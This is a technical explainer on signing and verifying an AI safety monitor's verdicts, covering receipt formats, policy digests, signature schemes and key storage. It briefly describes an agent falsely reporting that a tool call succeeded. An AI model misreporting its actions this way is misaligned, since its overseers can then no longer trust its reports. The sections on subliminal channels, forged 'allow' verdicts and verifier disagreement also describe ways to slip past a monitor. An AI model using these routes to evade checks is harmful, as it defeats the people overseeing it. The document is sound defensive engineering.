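Services often use one key to sign more than one kind of message. Suppose the monitoring service also proves its identity to other servers by signing whatever random challenge they send. A hostile server could send the canonical bytes of a false "allow" as its challenge and receive a valid signature on it. *Domain separation* prevents this by putting a fixed label for each kind of message in front of the message before hashing or signing. The SSH file-signing format in FreeBSD's source code starts the signed data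 with the six characters "SSHSIG", so that a signature on a file can never be used as a login signature.

AIREP applies the idea twice in version 0.2 of its format. Write *t* for the type of record, which is "decision", "control", "execution" or "effect", and *B* for the record without its own hash and signature. JCS(*B*) is the canonical form of *B*, LF is a line break, and ‖ joins pieces end to end. Then

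P_H = "AIREP/0.2/hash/" ‖ *t* ‖ LF ‖ JCS(*B*)

*h* = "sha256:" ‖ hex(SHA-256(P_H))

P_S = "AIREP/0.2/sig/" ‖ *t* ‖ LF ‖ "ed25519" ‖ LF ‖ *h*

The producer stores *h* in the record and signs P_S. For a monitor's verdict, P_S has three lines:

```
AIREP/0.2/sig/decision
ed25519
sha256:4be0...d217
```

The signature covers the record only through *h*, so a verifier has to recompute *h* from the record instead of trusting the stored value. The labels ensure that a signature on a decision cannot count as one on an execution, and that a signature for one version of the format is not valid for another. A line break is a safe separator because the labels contain none and the canonical form writes any line break inside text as `\n`. A verifier takes the label from the record's declared version and type, and must not try the other labels if verification fails.

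Farley's signing input has no such label, but the required `type` field inside the record serves the same purpose if every program using the key checks it.

### Farley's receipt format

Farley's receipts come in two shapes. In the *envelope* shape, which he recommends for new programs, the record sits in one field and the signature in another:

```json
{
  "payload": { "type": "example:monitor-verdict", "verdict": "allow" },
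  "signature": { "alg": "EdDSA", "kid": "monitor-key-7", "sig": "5f0c..." }
}
```

The signer canonicalises the contents of `payload` and signs the resulting bytes without hashing them first, because Ed25519 does its own hashing. In the older *flat* shape, the record's fields sit at the top level beside a `signature` field that holds only the signature value, and the signer canonicalises everything except that field. A verifier has to work out which shape it has first, because the wrong rule gives different bytes and a genuine receipt then fails verification.

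In the envelope shape, the signature does not cover `alg`, the label for the signature algorithm, or `kid`, the key identifier, so someone can change either without changing the signed bytes. Farley argues that this is harmless because the altered receipt then fails verification, but he forbids verifiers from treating the two values as part of what the signer attested. The signed `issuer_id` has to match `kid`, which gives the key identifier a protected copy that the algorithm label lacks. Flat receipts carry both values at the top level, so their signatures cover them.

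Farley's verifier uses the algorithm named in the receipt, even though the signature doesn't cover that label. AIREP also leaves its algorithm label unsigned, but verifiers ignore it and use the algorithm they have on file for that signer. Chueayen ties the algorithm to the receipt's version number, which the signature covers. AIREP's and Chueayen's approaches both seem safer than relying on an unsigned label.

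A receipt can also include evidence from other parties, such as an authorisation server's signed statement that someone approved the transfer. Farley warns that the receipt's signer writes these entries and could make them up. An entry counts as independent only if it carries the other party's signature. The verifier must also have obtained that party's key separately and, as with AIREP's witnesses, have grounds to accept the key as independent.

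Even then, the other party signs only the kind of evidence, its state, a reference and sometimes a date. It does not sign the session or the decision, so the same approval can appear in many receipts. For example, the company could attach last month's approval to today's transfer. If the reference were the `action_digest`, an auditor could see which transfer the person had approved.

### The policy digest

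An auditor should be able to recompute the policy digest without asking the company how it was made. Farley's latest revision fixes the method. The issuer hashes each policy file separately and lists the results in a *manifest*:

```
M = { "construction": "acta-policy-digest-v1",
      "engine": "builtin",
      "files": [ { "name": "limits.txt", "sha256": "..." },
                 { "name": "rules.txt",  "sha256": "..." } ] }

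policy_digest = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(JCS(M)))
```

Joining the files end to end and hashing the result would lose the boundaries between them, although it would be simpler. Suppose one file limits how many transfers an agent can make each hour and another limits their size in megabytes. Limits of "1" and "25" would give the same digest as "12" and "5", because both pairs join to "125", but the first policy allows one transfer of up to 25 megabytes and the second allows twelve of up to 5. Putting a separator between the files doesn't reliably prevent this, because a file could contain the separator.

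The manifest includes file names, so renaming a file changes the digest. The issuer sorts the files by name, so the order in which a computer reads them doesn't affect the digest. This sort uses Unicode code points, whereas RFC 8785 requires sorting field names by UTF-16 code units. The two orders agree for ordinary names but can differ for names with emoji, so an implementer who uses the same sorting routine for both could get a different digest.

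Farley expects issuers to publish the files at a web address that contains the digest, though they can also share them privately. A company may prefer to share a safety monitor's files privately, since publishing the exact rules would help people evade it. The digest covers only the policy files. If the monitor is a language model, its weights can change while the digest stays the same, so the example has a separate `monitor_version`.

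### Where implementations have disagreed

Both formats have needed repairs to their byte rules. Emek Can Doğru, an outside implementer, wrote a program that produced records for version 0.1 of AIREP. His work showed that the text allowed more than one reasonable reading of which bytes the signature covered and how to write the signature down. According to Abak, the official verifiers rejected records that followed the alternative readings. Version 0.2 had already settled both points by then, so his work confirmed that the old ambiguity could mislead a careful reader.

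Two successive revisions of Farley's draft were inconsistent about which bytes to sign. The revision Farley published on 25 April 2026 specified signing a hash of the canonical record in one section and the canonical record itself elsewhere. Sam Gardner noticed the conflict. The next revision, from 28 June, fixed it but used the word "payload" for two different things, so its sections still specified different bytes. Michael Msebenzi found this by building his own verifier and recomputing the results.

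The list of changes that the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force) publishes with the August revision reports what happened next. When Farley checked the programs already in use, the contradiction turned out to describe two real kinds of receipt, the envelope and the flat shape. Both verified under their own rule. The same list records other disagreements:

- Some programs linked each receipt to the last by hashing the record alone, and others hashed the record with its signature.
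- Some wrote that hash in hexadecimal and others in base64url.
- The draft fixed the signature's length at a value that its own recommended algorithms could not meet.
- It also defined a signed field for the identity of the program that later checked the receipt, which no signer could have filled in.

Most of these faults made genuine records fail rather than letting forgeries through. That is still dangerous, because staff who see genuine verdicts rejected may switch the check off. One fault did allow an attack, because older versions of Farley's software cut policy digests to 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits. Someone who can vary the wording of two policies needs only about 2³² attempts (four billion) to find a strict one and a lax one with the same truncated digest. An operator could then apply the lax policy and show the auditor the strict one.

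The issuer of one of Dalugoda's tokens signs it while its list of delegations is empty, and each agent that passes the task on adds an entry. To check the issuer's signature, a verifier has to empty the list as well as remove the signature field before canonicalising the token, or the check will fail. Each new entry's signature covers the earlier entries with their signatures but the new entry without its own, and the verifier has to reproduce that arrangement too.

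These problems came from text that described the bytes imprecisely, not from a weakness in Ed25519 or SHA-256, and people found them by writing a second program from that text. Mih and Sokolov propose that every record format declare its canonicalisation method and the fields it leaves out of the hash. Such a declaration would have exposed the conflict between Farley's two shapes much earlier.

### Guessable digests and salted commitments

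A digest does not hide content that someone can guess. Suppose the outgoing file is a standard letter that differs only in an employee's salary, a whole number of euros up to 200,000. Anyone with the template and the record can hash every version and find the one that matches `item_digest`. At a million hashes a second, this takes a fifth of a second. The same method works on the destination address if the attacker has a list of the company's contacts. Chueayen tells users to treat such digests as potentially personal data.

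One defence is to compute the digest with a secret key, so that outsiders cannot test their guesses. But then the auditor needs the key to check the file against the digest. Deleting sensitive fields from a record before sharing it makes signature verification fail. For example, Dalugoda lets agents remove the authorising person's details from a token, but the resulting copy can no longer be verified.

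Farley's optional *commitment mode* lets the company reveal one field and keep the others hidden. The signer gives each field its own *salt*, a random value of at least 16 bytes, and hashes the field's name, salt and value together. It then combines the hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Cryptographers call this structure a *Merkle tree*. The signed record contains only the root. For the four fields `action_digest`, `agent_id`, `destination` and `item_digest`, in that order:

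L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ JCS({name, salt, value})) for each field

N₁ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)

N₂ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)

root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N₁ ‖ N₂)

To reveal the destination, the company gives the auditor the address, its salt, L₄ and N₁. She computes L₃, then N₂, then the root, and compares the root with the one in the signed record. She learns nothing useful about the other three fields, because to check a guess at any of them, she would also have to guess its salt. If the fields shared a salt, revealing one would let her test guesses about the others.

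The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 again provide domain separation, which stops anyone from presenting a combined hash as a field. Including the name stops anyone from presenting one field's value as another's. If the number of fields is not a power of two, implementers can disagree about the tree's shape. For the last of five fields, Farley's rule needs one neighbouring hash, while programs that pad the tree to eight leaves need three.

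The verdict has to stay readable because the gate needs it. The company must also keep the salts for as long as an auditor may ask for the fields. Once it destroys a salt, nobody can test guesses against that field, which may help if the company has to delete personal data without breaking old signatures. Commitment mode does not protect a plain digest left elsewhere in the same record. Farley also lets a receipt include a preview of up to 256 characters of the data it refers to, although another part of his draft forbids raw prompts and tool arguments. A company with confidential files should leave the preview out.

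## Choosing a signature scheme

A verdict record is a few hundred bytes long, and any modern signature scheme can sign it. The schemes differ mainly in how they fail. Some leak the signing key if a random number repeats, and a large enough quantum computer would break the most widely used ones.

### Ed25519 step by step

Ed25519, the scheme in both Farley's format and AIREP, works with points on a fixed curve. Adding two points on the curve gives a third, and [*n*]B means the sum of *n* copies of a public point B. A computer can find [*n*]B quickly even when *n* has 76 digits, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover *n* from [*n*]B. The sum of L copies of B, where L is a prime slightly above 2²⁵², is the neutral point, which behaves like zero. Multiples of B therefore repeat after L steps, so signers can do their arithmetic modulo L.

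Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *EdDSA*, specify the steps. For a record M, the monitoring service does the following:

1. **Key.** It generates 32 random bytes once and hashes them with SHA-512 to get 64 bytes. It fixes a few bits of the first half and reads the result as a secret number *s*. The public key is the point A = [*s*]B, which takes 32 bytes to store. The second half, the *prefix*, also stays secret.
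2. **Nonce.** It computes *r* = SHA-512(prefix ‖ M), a secret number specific to this record.
3. **Commitment.** It computes the point R = [*r*]B.
4. **Challenge.** It computes *c* = SHA-512(R ‖ A ‖ M).
5. **Response.** It computes S = (*r* + *c* × *s*) mod L. The signature is R followed by S, 64 bytes in total.

The gate knows A, M and the signature. It recomputes *c* and accepts if

[S]B = R + [*c*]A.

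The equation holds for an honest signature because

[S]B = [*r* + *c* × *s*]B = [*r*]B + [*c*]([*s*]B) = R + [*c*]A.

The same pattern holds for small numbers if multiplication modulo 23 replaces point addition and 2ⁿ replaces [*n*]B. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so L is 11. If the secret *s* is 7, the public key is 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. With a nonce of 5, R is 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. If the challenge is 3, S is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2⁴ = 16 for one side of the equation and 9 × 13³ = 19,773 for the other, which is also 16 modulo 23.

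A forger who could pick the challenge *c* first could choose any S and compute R = [S]B − [*c*]A to get a valid signature. Hashing R into the challenge prevents this, because the forger has to fix R before learning *c* and then needs *s* to find a matching S.

The signer needs a random number generator only once, to make the key, and signing the same record again gives the same signature. A signing function that takes the public key A as a separate input can still expose the private key. If an attacker gets it to sign one record twice with different values of A, the nonce stays the same but the challenge changes, and the two responses reveal *s*. The function should compute A itself.

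Josefsson and Liusvaara also point out that Ed25519 stays secure even if someone learns to find collisions in its hash function. AIREP loses this advantage because it signs a SHA-256 digest of the record. The loss is small for monitoring verdicts, which already refer to files and policies by their SHA-256 digests.

### ECDSA and the repeated nonce

ECDSA is an older elliptic-curve scheme, most often used with a curve called P-256. The signer has a secret number *d* and a public key Q = [*d*]G, where G is a public point that repeats after *n* steps. To sign a record whose digest is *z*, the signer picks a fresh random nonce *k* and computes

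*u* = the x-coordinate of [*k*]G, modulo *n*

*v* = (*z* + *u* × *d*) / *k*, modulo *n*.

The signature is the pair (*u*, *v*), usually written (*r*, *s*). Division here means multiplying by the modular inverse. The verifier computes the point [*z*/*v*]G + [*u*/*v*]Q and checks that its x-coordinate is *u*. This works because the two terms add up to [(*z* + *u* × *d*)/*v*]G, which is [*k*]G.

The whole scheme depends on *k*. Suppose the monitor signs two records with digests *z*₁ and *z*₂ and uses the same *k* for both. Both signatures then have the same *u*, so anyone reading the archive can spot the repeat. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the secret:

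*v*₁ − *v*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *k*, so *k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

*d* = (*v*₁ × *k* − *z*₁) / *u*.

Everything on the right-hand side is public or already computed. The reader can now sign any verdict in the monitor's name.

In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that it had recovered the ECDSA key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. The key was recoverable because Sony's signing program had used a constant where it needed a random number, or nonce. In August 2013 thieves emptied Bitcoin wallets on Android phones after a faulty Java random number generator repeated nonces. Even if only some of a nonce's bits are predictable, an attacker with enough signatures can often recover the key, and a busy monitor publishes many signatures.

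Ed25519 would leak the secret in the same way if its nonce repeated. In the small example, a second record with nonce 5 and challenge 8 gives S = 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which is 6 modulo 11. The attacker divides the difference in responses, 4 − 6, by the difference in challenges, 3 − 8, and gets 2/5. Modulo 11, this equals 7, the secret. Ed25519 avoids the problem by deriving the nonce from the record. An ECDSA signer can do much the same with RFC 6979, published in 2013, without any change to verifiers.

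ECDSA is also not strongly unforgeable. If (*u*, *v*) is a valid signature, so is (*u*, *n* − *v*), where *n* is the group order, and anyone can compute the second from the first. A gate that uses ECDSA should therefore block replays by remembering each record's nonce or sequence number, not its signature. Ed25519 verifiers prevent the equivalent change by rejecting any signature whose *S* value is not below the group order *L*.

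Some cryptographers have long distrusted P-256 because nobody could explain the seed values the US government used to generate the curve. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its internal models had found where the seeds came from, which makes a deliberate weakness much less likely.

### RSA-PSS

RSA-PSS adds the padding that the RSA example with modulus 33 lacked. The signer hashes the record, joins the digest to a random value called a salt, and hashes again. The signer then hides the salt under a mask computed from the second digest, pads the result to the length of the modulus, and applies the secret exponent. The verifier applies the public exponent, removes the mask to recover the salt, and recomputes the second digest to check that it matches.

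Signing with a bad random number generator does not expose an RSA-PSS key, and the salt can be empty. The drawbacks of RSA-PSS are size and slow signing. RSA with a 3,072-bit modulus gives about the same security as Ed25519, but its signatures are six times as long. There is little reason to choose RSA-PSS for a new monitoring system unless the company's existing hardware or certificates require RSA.

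### The post-quantum standards

A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could use Shor's algorithm to compute the signing key from the public key in RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists all three schemes as vulnerable and names two replacements, which NIST standardised in August 2024.

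**ML-DSA**, which NIST developed from a submission called CRYSTALS-Dilithium, relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small errors. The signer has two secret lists of small numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and publishes a large table of numbers X and *t* = X*s*₁ + *s*₂. If *s*₂ were not added, anyone could find *s*₁ by ordinary algebra, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it once *s*₂ is added, even with a quantum computer.

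Signing resembles Ed25519. The signer picks a random list of fairly small numbers *y* and computes *w* = X*y*. It hashes the leading digits of *w* together with the record to get a challenge *c*, then computes the response *z* = *y* + *c* × *s*₁. The verifier computes X*z* − *c* × *t*, which equals *w* − *c* × *s*₂. Since *c* and *s*₂ are small, the leading digits are still those of *w*, and hashing them with the record gives *c* again. The standard also compresses the public key. The signer discards any *z* that would reveal something about *s*₁ and starts again, so signing time varies from record to record. At the middle security level, a signature takes about five tries on average.

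**SLH-DSA**, developed from SPHINCS+, needs only a sound hash function. The basic idea is a key that signs one bit. The signer makes two random secrets, publishes their digests, and later reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published digest. Using the key again could reveal both secrets, which would let anyone sign either bit. SLH-DSA puts many keys, each safe for one or a few uses, under a single root digest. The record itself determines which of them the signer uses, and there are so many that dangerous reuse is extremely unlikely.

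Two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, have shorter signatures, but the signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. Moody and colleagues say this makes the schemes unsuitable for general use. A monitoring server restored from last night's backup, for example, would reuse the keys it had used since then.

**Falcon** is a third option, but NIST has not yet finished its standard. Like ML-DSA, it rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The signer hashes the record to a target point and uses its secret to find a nearby grid point, which gives much shorter signatures than ML-DSA's. In September 2025, Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described the draft standard as basically written and awaiting approval, and listed the scheme's floating-point arithmetic as a special challenge. IETF (2025) expected publication in late 2026 or early 2027. Prest's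 *Falcon without floating-point* still called it a future standard in August 2026. NIST is also evaluating nine other signature schemes, which reached a third round in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

The ML-DSA and SLH-DSA sizes below come from NIST's standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205. The Falcon sizes come from its submission and could still change.

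| Scheme | Rests on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA, P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-PSS, 3,072 bits | Factoring | 384 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (short signatures) | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |
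| SLH-DSA-128f (fast signing) | Hash functions | 32 | 17,088 |
| Falcon-512 | Lattices | 897 | 666 |

Implementers should take signature sizes from the standards. Regenscheid's (2026) slides on NIST's plans list 4,595 bytes for an ML-DSA-87 signature, which was the length in the earlier Dilithium submission. The standardized signature is 32 bytes longer, so a database column of the listed width would cut off the end and every signature would fail verification. Farley's format writes signatures in hexadecimal, which doubles their length, so an ML-DSA-65 signature takes 6,618 characters, several times the length of the verdict it signs.

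### How long a verdict must stay checkable

Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published the final NIST report in October. NIST plans to deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key cryptography after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Data owners may keep using a deprecated method if they accept the risk, but a disallowed method is prohibited for the stated purpose (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The 2024 draft applied the 2030 deprecation to schemes with about 112-bit security, such as RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus. Ed25519 and P-256 are stronger than that, but press accounts of the final report don't distinguish between schemes by strength, so a company should plan for these to be deprecated after 2030 too.

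Sensitive US federal systems have less time. An executive order signed in June 2026 requires them to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by 31 December 2031, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. These dates do not bind ordinary private companies, although their government customers may require them to meet the same deadlines.

The dates may also become earlier. On 3 December 2026 NIST said it would publish a faster timetable, after reviewing research by Anthropic, but gave no new dates. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* adds that US security agencies do not regard recent discoveries by AI companies as an immediate or widespread threat.

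How urgently a verdict needs a post-quantum signature depends on when someone checks it. The gate checks an "allow" verdict within about a second, so a quantum computer built in 2036 cannot affect a check made in 2026. Moody and colleagues likewise say that authentication in general is safe as long as the scheme is unbroken when the check happens.

An auditor may check a verdict's signature much later, when it may no longer prove that the monitor issued the verdict. Someone with a quantum computer could derive the monitor's old signing key from its public key and use it to sign a forged "allow" dated October 2026. The 2024 draft's *legacy use* category lets people verify old signatures made with a retired scheme, but it does not help the auditor tell a genuine old signature from a new forgery with an old date.

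Moody and colleagues cite Mosca's theorem to decide when to start moving to a new scheme. If data must stay secure for *X* years and the move takes *Y* years, the owner has to begin before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old scheme. They apply it to encrypted data, but it fits archived signatures too. Suppose the company may have to answer for a verdict for ten years and needs three years to change its software. If a quantum computer that can break Ed25519 is less than 13 years away, some verdicts will become forgeable while the company may still have to answer for them.

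The company can protect its old records without re-signing each one, because quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than classical signatures. Farley notes that the best known quantum attack would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find an input matching a given SHA-256 digest. The company can therefore combine the digests of a million old records into one Merkle root, have it signed with a post-quantum key, and give a copy to an outside party. If this happens before anyone can break Ed25519, a record under that root cannot be a later forgery, even if the old key has since been compromised.

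### Hybrid signatures and replaceable algorithms

ML-DSA is much newer than RSA, and someone may yet find a flaw in it or in the software that implements it. A *hybrid* or *dual* signature signs the same record with two schemes and requires both signatures to verify, so a forger has to break both schemes. Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 signatures together take 3,373 bytes, 64 more than ML-DSA-65 alone.

The verifier must require both signatures. If it accepts a record with only one, an attacker can strip off the stronger signature and forge the weaker. Moody and colleagues permit dual signatures as long as NIST has approved at least one of the two schemes. They warn that the extra complexity can create security risks, and that users will probably have to move again later to post-quantum schemes alone. Farley's envelope holds one signature and one algorithm name, so a company using it would have to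 register a name for the combined scheme or keep the second signature outside the receipt.

A long-lived format needs a way to name its signature algorithm, so that signers can replace it without changing everything else. Farley requires verifiers to support Ed25519, says they should support P-256, and recommends ML-DSA-65 for new deployments. If a company follows this recommendation, a partner whose verifier supports only Ed25519 can't verify its receipts. Farley allows one chain to contain receipts signed with different algorithms, so a company can switch without starting a new chain, and publishes a test in which an Ed25519 receipt comes before an ML-DSA-65 one. AIREP is stricter. Its version 0.2 allows only Ed25519, so changing the scheme requires a new version.

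### When two verifiers disagree

The gate and the auditor may run different Ed25519 libraries, and the two can give opposite answers on the same signature. Josefsson and Liusvaara specify the check as

[8][S]B = [8]R + [8][*c*]A,

but they allow implementers to leave out the 8s. Honest signatures pass either way. The curve has 8 × L points, though, and a few of them, the *small-order* points, vanish when multiplied by 8. Let T be one of these. A dishonest signer computes R′ = [*r*]B + T, derives the challenge from R′, and computes S as usual. The check without the 8s fails because T is left over on one side. The check with them passes because [8]T is zero.

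Only the holder of the signing key can do this, because changing R changes the challenge, and computing a valid S then requires the secret scalar *s*. This doesn't help an outside attacker, but it might help a company that signs its own verdicts. The company could sign an "allow" verdict that its gate accepts and the auditor's library rejects, send the file, and later tell the partner that the record was forged.

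Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko tested popular libraries on such edge cases in *Taming the many EdDSAs* (2020) and found that most did not follow the latest recommendations. They also discuss public keys that are small-order points, which can make one signature valid for more than one message. Some verifiers check signatures in batches for speed, which can give a different result from checking them individually.

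A verdict format should therefore specify which verification equation applies and require verifiers to reject small-order keys. The company and the auditor should run the published edge cases through both libraries before they rely on either. P-256 avoids this disagreement because its curve has no small-order points.

### Messages hidden in signatures

A signer who is free to choose the nonce can hide a message in the signature. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the treaty sensors, illustrated this in 1983 with two prisoners planning an escape. The warden reads every message but lets them sign what they send, so they pass the plan through the signatures. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

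An outside monitoring service that sees the company's confidential files and signs verdicts with ECDSA could leak those files through its signatures. To leak one byte, its software tries different nonces until the last eight bits of the signature equal that byte, which takes 256 attempts on average. Every signature is valid, and nobody can distinguish it from an ordinary one without knowing what to look for. Leaking a 10,000-byte file this way would take 10,000 verdicts. An accomplice who also has the signing key can use it to recover the nonce itself, so each Ed25519 signature can carry about 31 bytes.

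Ed25519 requires the signer to derive *r* from the prefix and the record, but the verifier doesn't have the prefix and can't check this. Software that picks *r* at random, or to carry a message, produces signatures that verify normally. Deterministic signing therefore prevents leaks only if somebody can check that the signer derived *r* as required.

One way to check that a device signs deterministically is to load the same key into a second, independently built device, which signs each record again and compares the results. Whoever runs the second device can then forge verdicts too. Comparing the signing software's output with published test signatures is easier, but the software could behave differently once it is in service. RSA-PSS with an empty salt avoids both problems, since each record has exactly one valid signature and any verifier can confirm that the salt is empty, but it is not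 quantum-resistant. Falcon is quantum-resistant, but *FIPS 206 Status Update* (Mattsson, 2025) quotes a plan from Perlner's talk to allow only randomised signing. If the final standard keeps that plan, Falcon will not help.

A dishonest monitor could also leak data through the record itself. The example record has a random `nonce` field, which the monitor could fill with stolen data far more easily than it could search for suitable signatures. The gate can prevent this by choosing the nonce and sending it with the request. A company whose monitor runs entirely on its own machines can probably ignore subliminal channels. They matter more when an outside firm reads confidential files and its signed verdicts are sent outside the company.

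### Which scheme to use

A live gate should use Ed25519. Its signatures are small, signing needs no random numbers, and the gate checks each verdict long before a quantum computer could forge a signature. The company should still specify one verification equation and build the software so that it can switch to ML-DSA before 2030.

An archive that people may consult for more than about five years also needs a post-quantum signature. If the records stay together, the most efficient approach is to keep Ed25519 on each one, sign a daily Merkle root with ML-DSA-65 or SLH-DSA, and lodge the root with an outside party. SLH-DSA suits this job because its signatures are large but needed only once a day, and its security depends only on its hash function. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft of further SLH-DSA versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times, which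 would fit even better. If the company hands out verdicts one at a time, it should sign each with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65.

**Some security chips support only P-256** but are still a good place to keep a key. A P-256 key that never leaves a chip is probably safer than an Ed25519 key in a file that the agent might read. The company should find out how the chip generates its nonces, prefer a chip that derives them from the record, and confirm that the auditor's verifier accepts P-256. The archive still needs its post-quantum signature, which a separate machine can add.

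## Managing the signing keys

Whichever scheme the company picks, the signing key must stay secret for as long as anyone accepts signatures made with it. Someone has to create the key, keep it where the monitor can use it, give verifiers the matching public key, and eventually replace it.

### What a key identifies

The monitoring service should generate its key pair on the machine or device that will sign, so that no other copy exists. A signing key needs no backup, because if the machine fails, the operator generates a new pair and the old public key still verifies the old records. Losing a decryption key is worse, as Figuera warns that a Sello owner who loses hers can never read her past receipts again.

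A key can stand for a whole organisation, one service, one software version or one running copy of a program. A single company-wide key is easy to publish, but it lets the payroll program sign monitoring verdicts, and a theft from any program that uses the key casts doubt on every signature made with it. With a key for each running copy, an attacker who breaks into one of twenty monitoring servers gets one key, and the company can cancel it while the other nineteen carry on, but the auditor has to keep track of twenty public keys. A key for each software version does not prove which version ran, because the operator decides which program gets the key. That proof has to come from remote attestation.

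At a minimum, the company should give each monitor a separate key in each environment. If the test and live systems share a key, a signed "allow" from a test can open the live gate, even if testers had set the threshold to 1 to see what happens when nearly everything passes.

The company also has to write down what each key is for. An entry in its key list might look like this:

```json
{
  "kid": "monitor-key-7",
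  "public_key": "h3Vn...Q0c",
  "organisation": "Example Monitoring Ltd",
  "service": "leak-monitor",
  "environment": "production",
  "record_type": "example:monitor-verdict",
  "valid_from": "2026-09-01",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-01"
}
```

The gate has to compare these limits with the record it is checking, because a signature check only shows that the key matches. The sample entry in Farley's draft contains the key, its identifier and its type. He recommends adding validity dates, but his format has no fields for the service or the environment, so a company that uses it must add them.

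### Where to keep the key

| Place | How an attacker could copy the key | What an intruder on the monitoring server can do without copying it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own memory | Run code inside the monitor, or read a memory dump | Sign anything |
| A separate signing process | Take over that process's user account or the whole machine | Request signatures |
| A cloud key service | Breach the provider | Request signatures with the monitor's login |
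| A hardware security module | Find a flaw in the device or attack it physically | Request signatures |
| An enclave | Find a flaw in the hardware or the enclave's code | Send false inputs and get them signed |

Keeping the key in the monitor's memory is the simplest and least secure option. Any library the monitor loads can read the key, and a crash may write it to disk with the rest of the memory.

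A separate signing process is a clear improvement if the company sets it up carefully. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes an open-source program of this kind, which runs between an AI agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each tool call. Programs usually pass their settings, including any secrets, to the programs they start. Epistemic Guard deletes its signing secrets from those settings before it starts a tool server, so a compromised server does not inherit them. If the key is in a file, only the owner's account can read it, but so can any other program running under that account. Maxwell therefore tells users who don't trust the other code on the machine to run the signer under its own account or in a container.

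A cloud key service holds the key on the provider's machines and signs what the monitor sends over the network, which delays each verdict. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, does the same job on the company's premises, and the company can set it up so that the key never leaves the device. An enclave keeps the key in an isolated part of an ordinary processor, and remote attestation can show which code has access to the key. Abak says that AIREP's beta release contains only development tools for keys and signing, with no design for production key services or hardware modules, so a company that adopts the format has to choose one of these arrangements itself.

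### Signing without stealing the key

Storing the key in hardware prevents copying but not misuse. An intruder who controls the monitoring server can send the hardware module a false record, such as "allow" with a score of 0.03, and the module will sign it as it would a record from the monitor. The intruder loses this ability once the company cuts off access, whereas someone who has copied the key can keep signing elsewhere. False verdicts signed before the cutoff will still pass verification.

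The company can make misuse harder by restricting what the signer accepts. A signer that takes any bytes will sign any verdict, so it should take only a file digest, an action digest and a score from the monitor, then fill in the threshold, verdict, time and sequence number itself. An intruder can still submit a false score, but cannot backdate a record or reuse a sequence number. The signer should also keep a list, on another machine, of everything it has signed. If that list has 1,200 entries for a day and the archive has 1,185 verdicts, the company knows to look for 15 unexplained signatures.

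Epistemic Guard applies the same idea to text written by a language model. An agent may tell its user "I have sent the file" when the tool returned an error or never ran. Maxwell's program writes each receipt from the messages that pass between the agent's software and the tool, and never from the agent's account of them. It distinguishes four outcomes:

- the tool ran and succeeded;
- the tool ran and reported an error;
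- the tool server rejected the call before running it;
- the tool server crashed during the call.

The program also sorts information into seven classes by where it came from, such as a verified tool result or something the user stated. It derives a signing key for each of five classes from one master secret. It has no function that creates a signer for the other two, which are the model's own narration and untrusted text from tools or web pages. The agent's long-term memory accepts only signed entries, so the agent cannot store its own claim as an established fact. The derivation works in one direction, so a thief who steals one of the five keys can't compute the others, but stealing the master secret gives access to all five.

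In Maxwell's tests, the program classified all 40 tool calls correctly, ten for each outcome, and leaked no keys to the tool servers. The memory store accepted 200 properly signed entries and blocked 100 others, half of them model narration and half signed with forged keys. Maxwell wrote both the program and the tests, which check behaviour he designed, so the results show that the software works as specified but provide little evidence of how well it would resist a skilled attacker.

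The missing function restricts only people who use the software as intended. Anyone with the master secret can sign model narration with an ordinary Ed25519 library. Maxwell also points out that an agent with direct command-line access can bypass the program, and that a tool server that falsely reports success will get a validly signed false receipt.

A company can use this design for its monitor. The signer should take the score from the monitor over a channel the agent cannot write to, and the record should contain text from the agent only as a digest.

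### Getting the public key to verifiers

Farley recommends that each issuer publish its public keys as a list at a fixed address on its own internet domain. This works well for a gate but less well for the partner's auditor, because the company can change the list at any time. If she checks a verdict a year later, the company may have removed the key that signed it. The company should therefore leave old public keys on the list, marked with the dates when they were in use, and she should keep dated copies of the list.

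A partner can avoid relying on the website by *pinning* the public key, which means obtaining it when the contract is signed and storing it in the partner's own verifier. Farley accepts pinned keys but prefers a key list whose web address an independent authority has authenticated or, failing that, an identity document that a verifier can check by a published procedure. If the company controls the contents of the list and the document, a key pinned before the dispute seems better than either for an auditor who suspects the company. She should pin the whole key, because the identifier Farley recommends contains only the first 12 characters of the encoded key, or about 70 bits.

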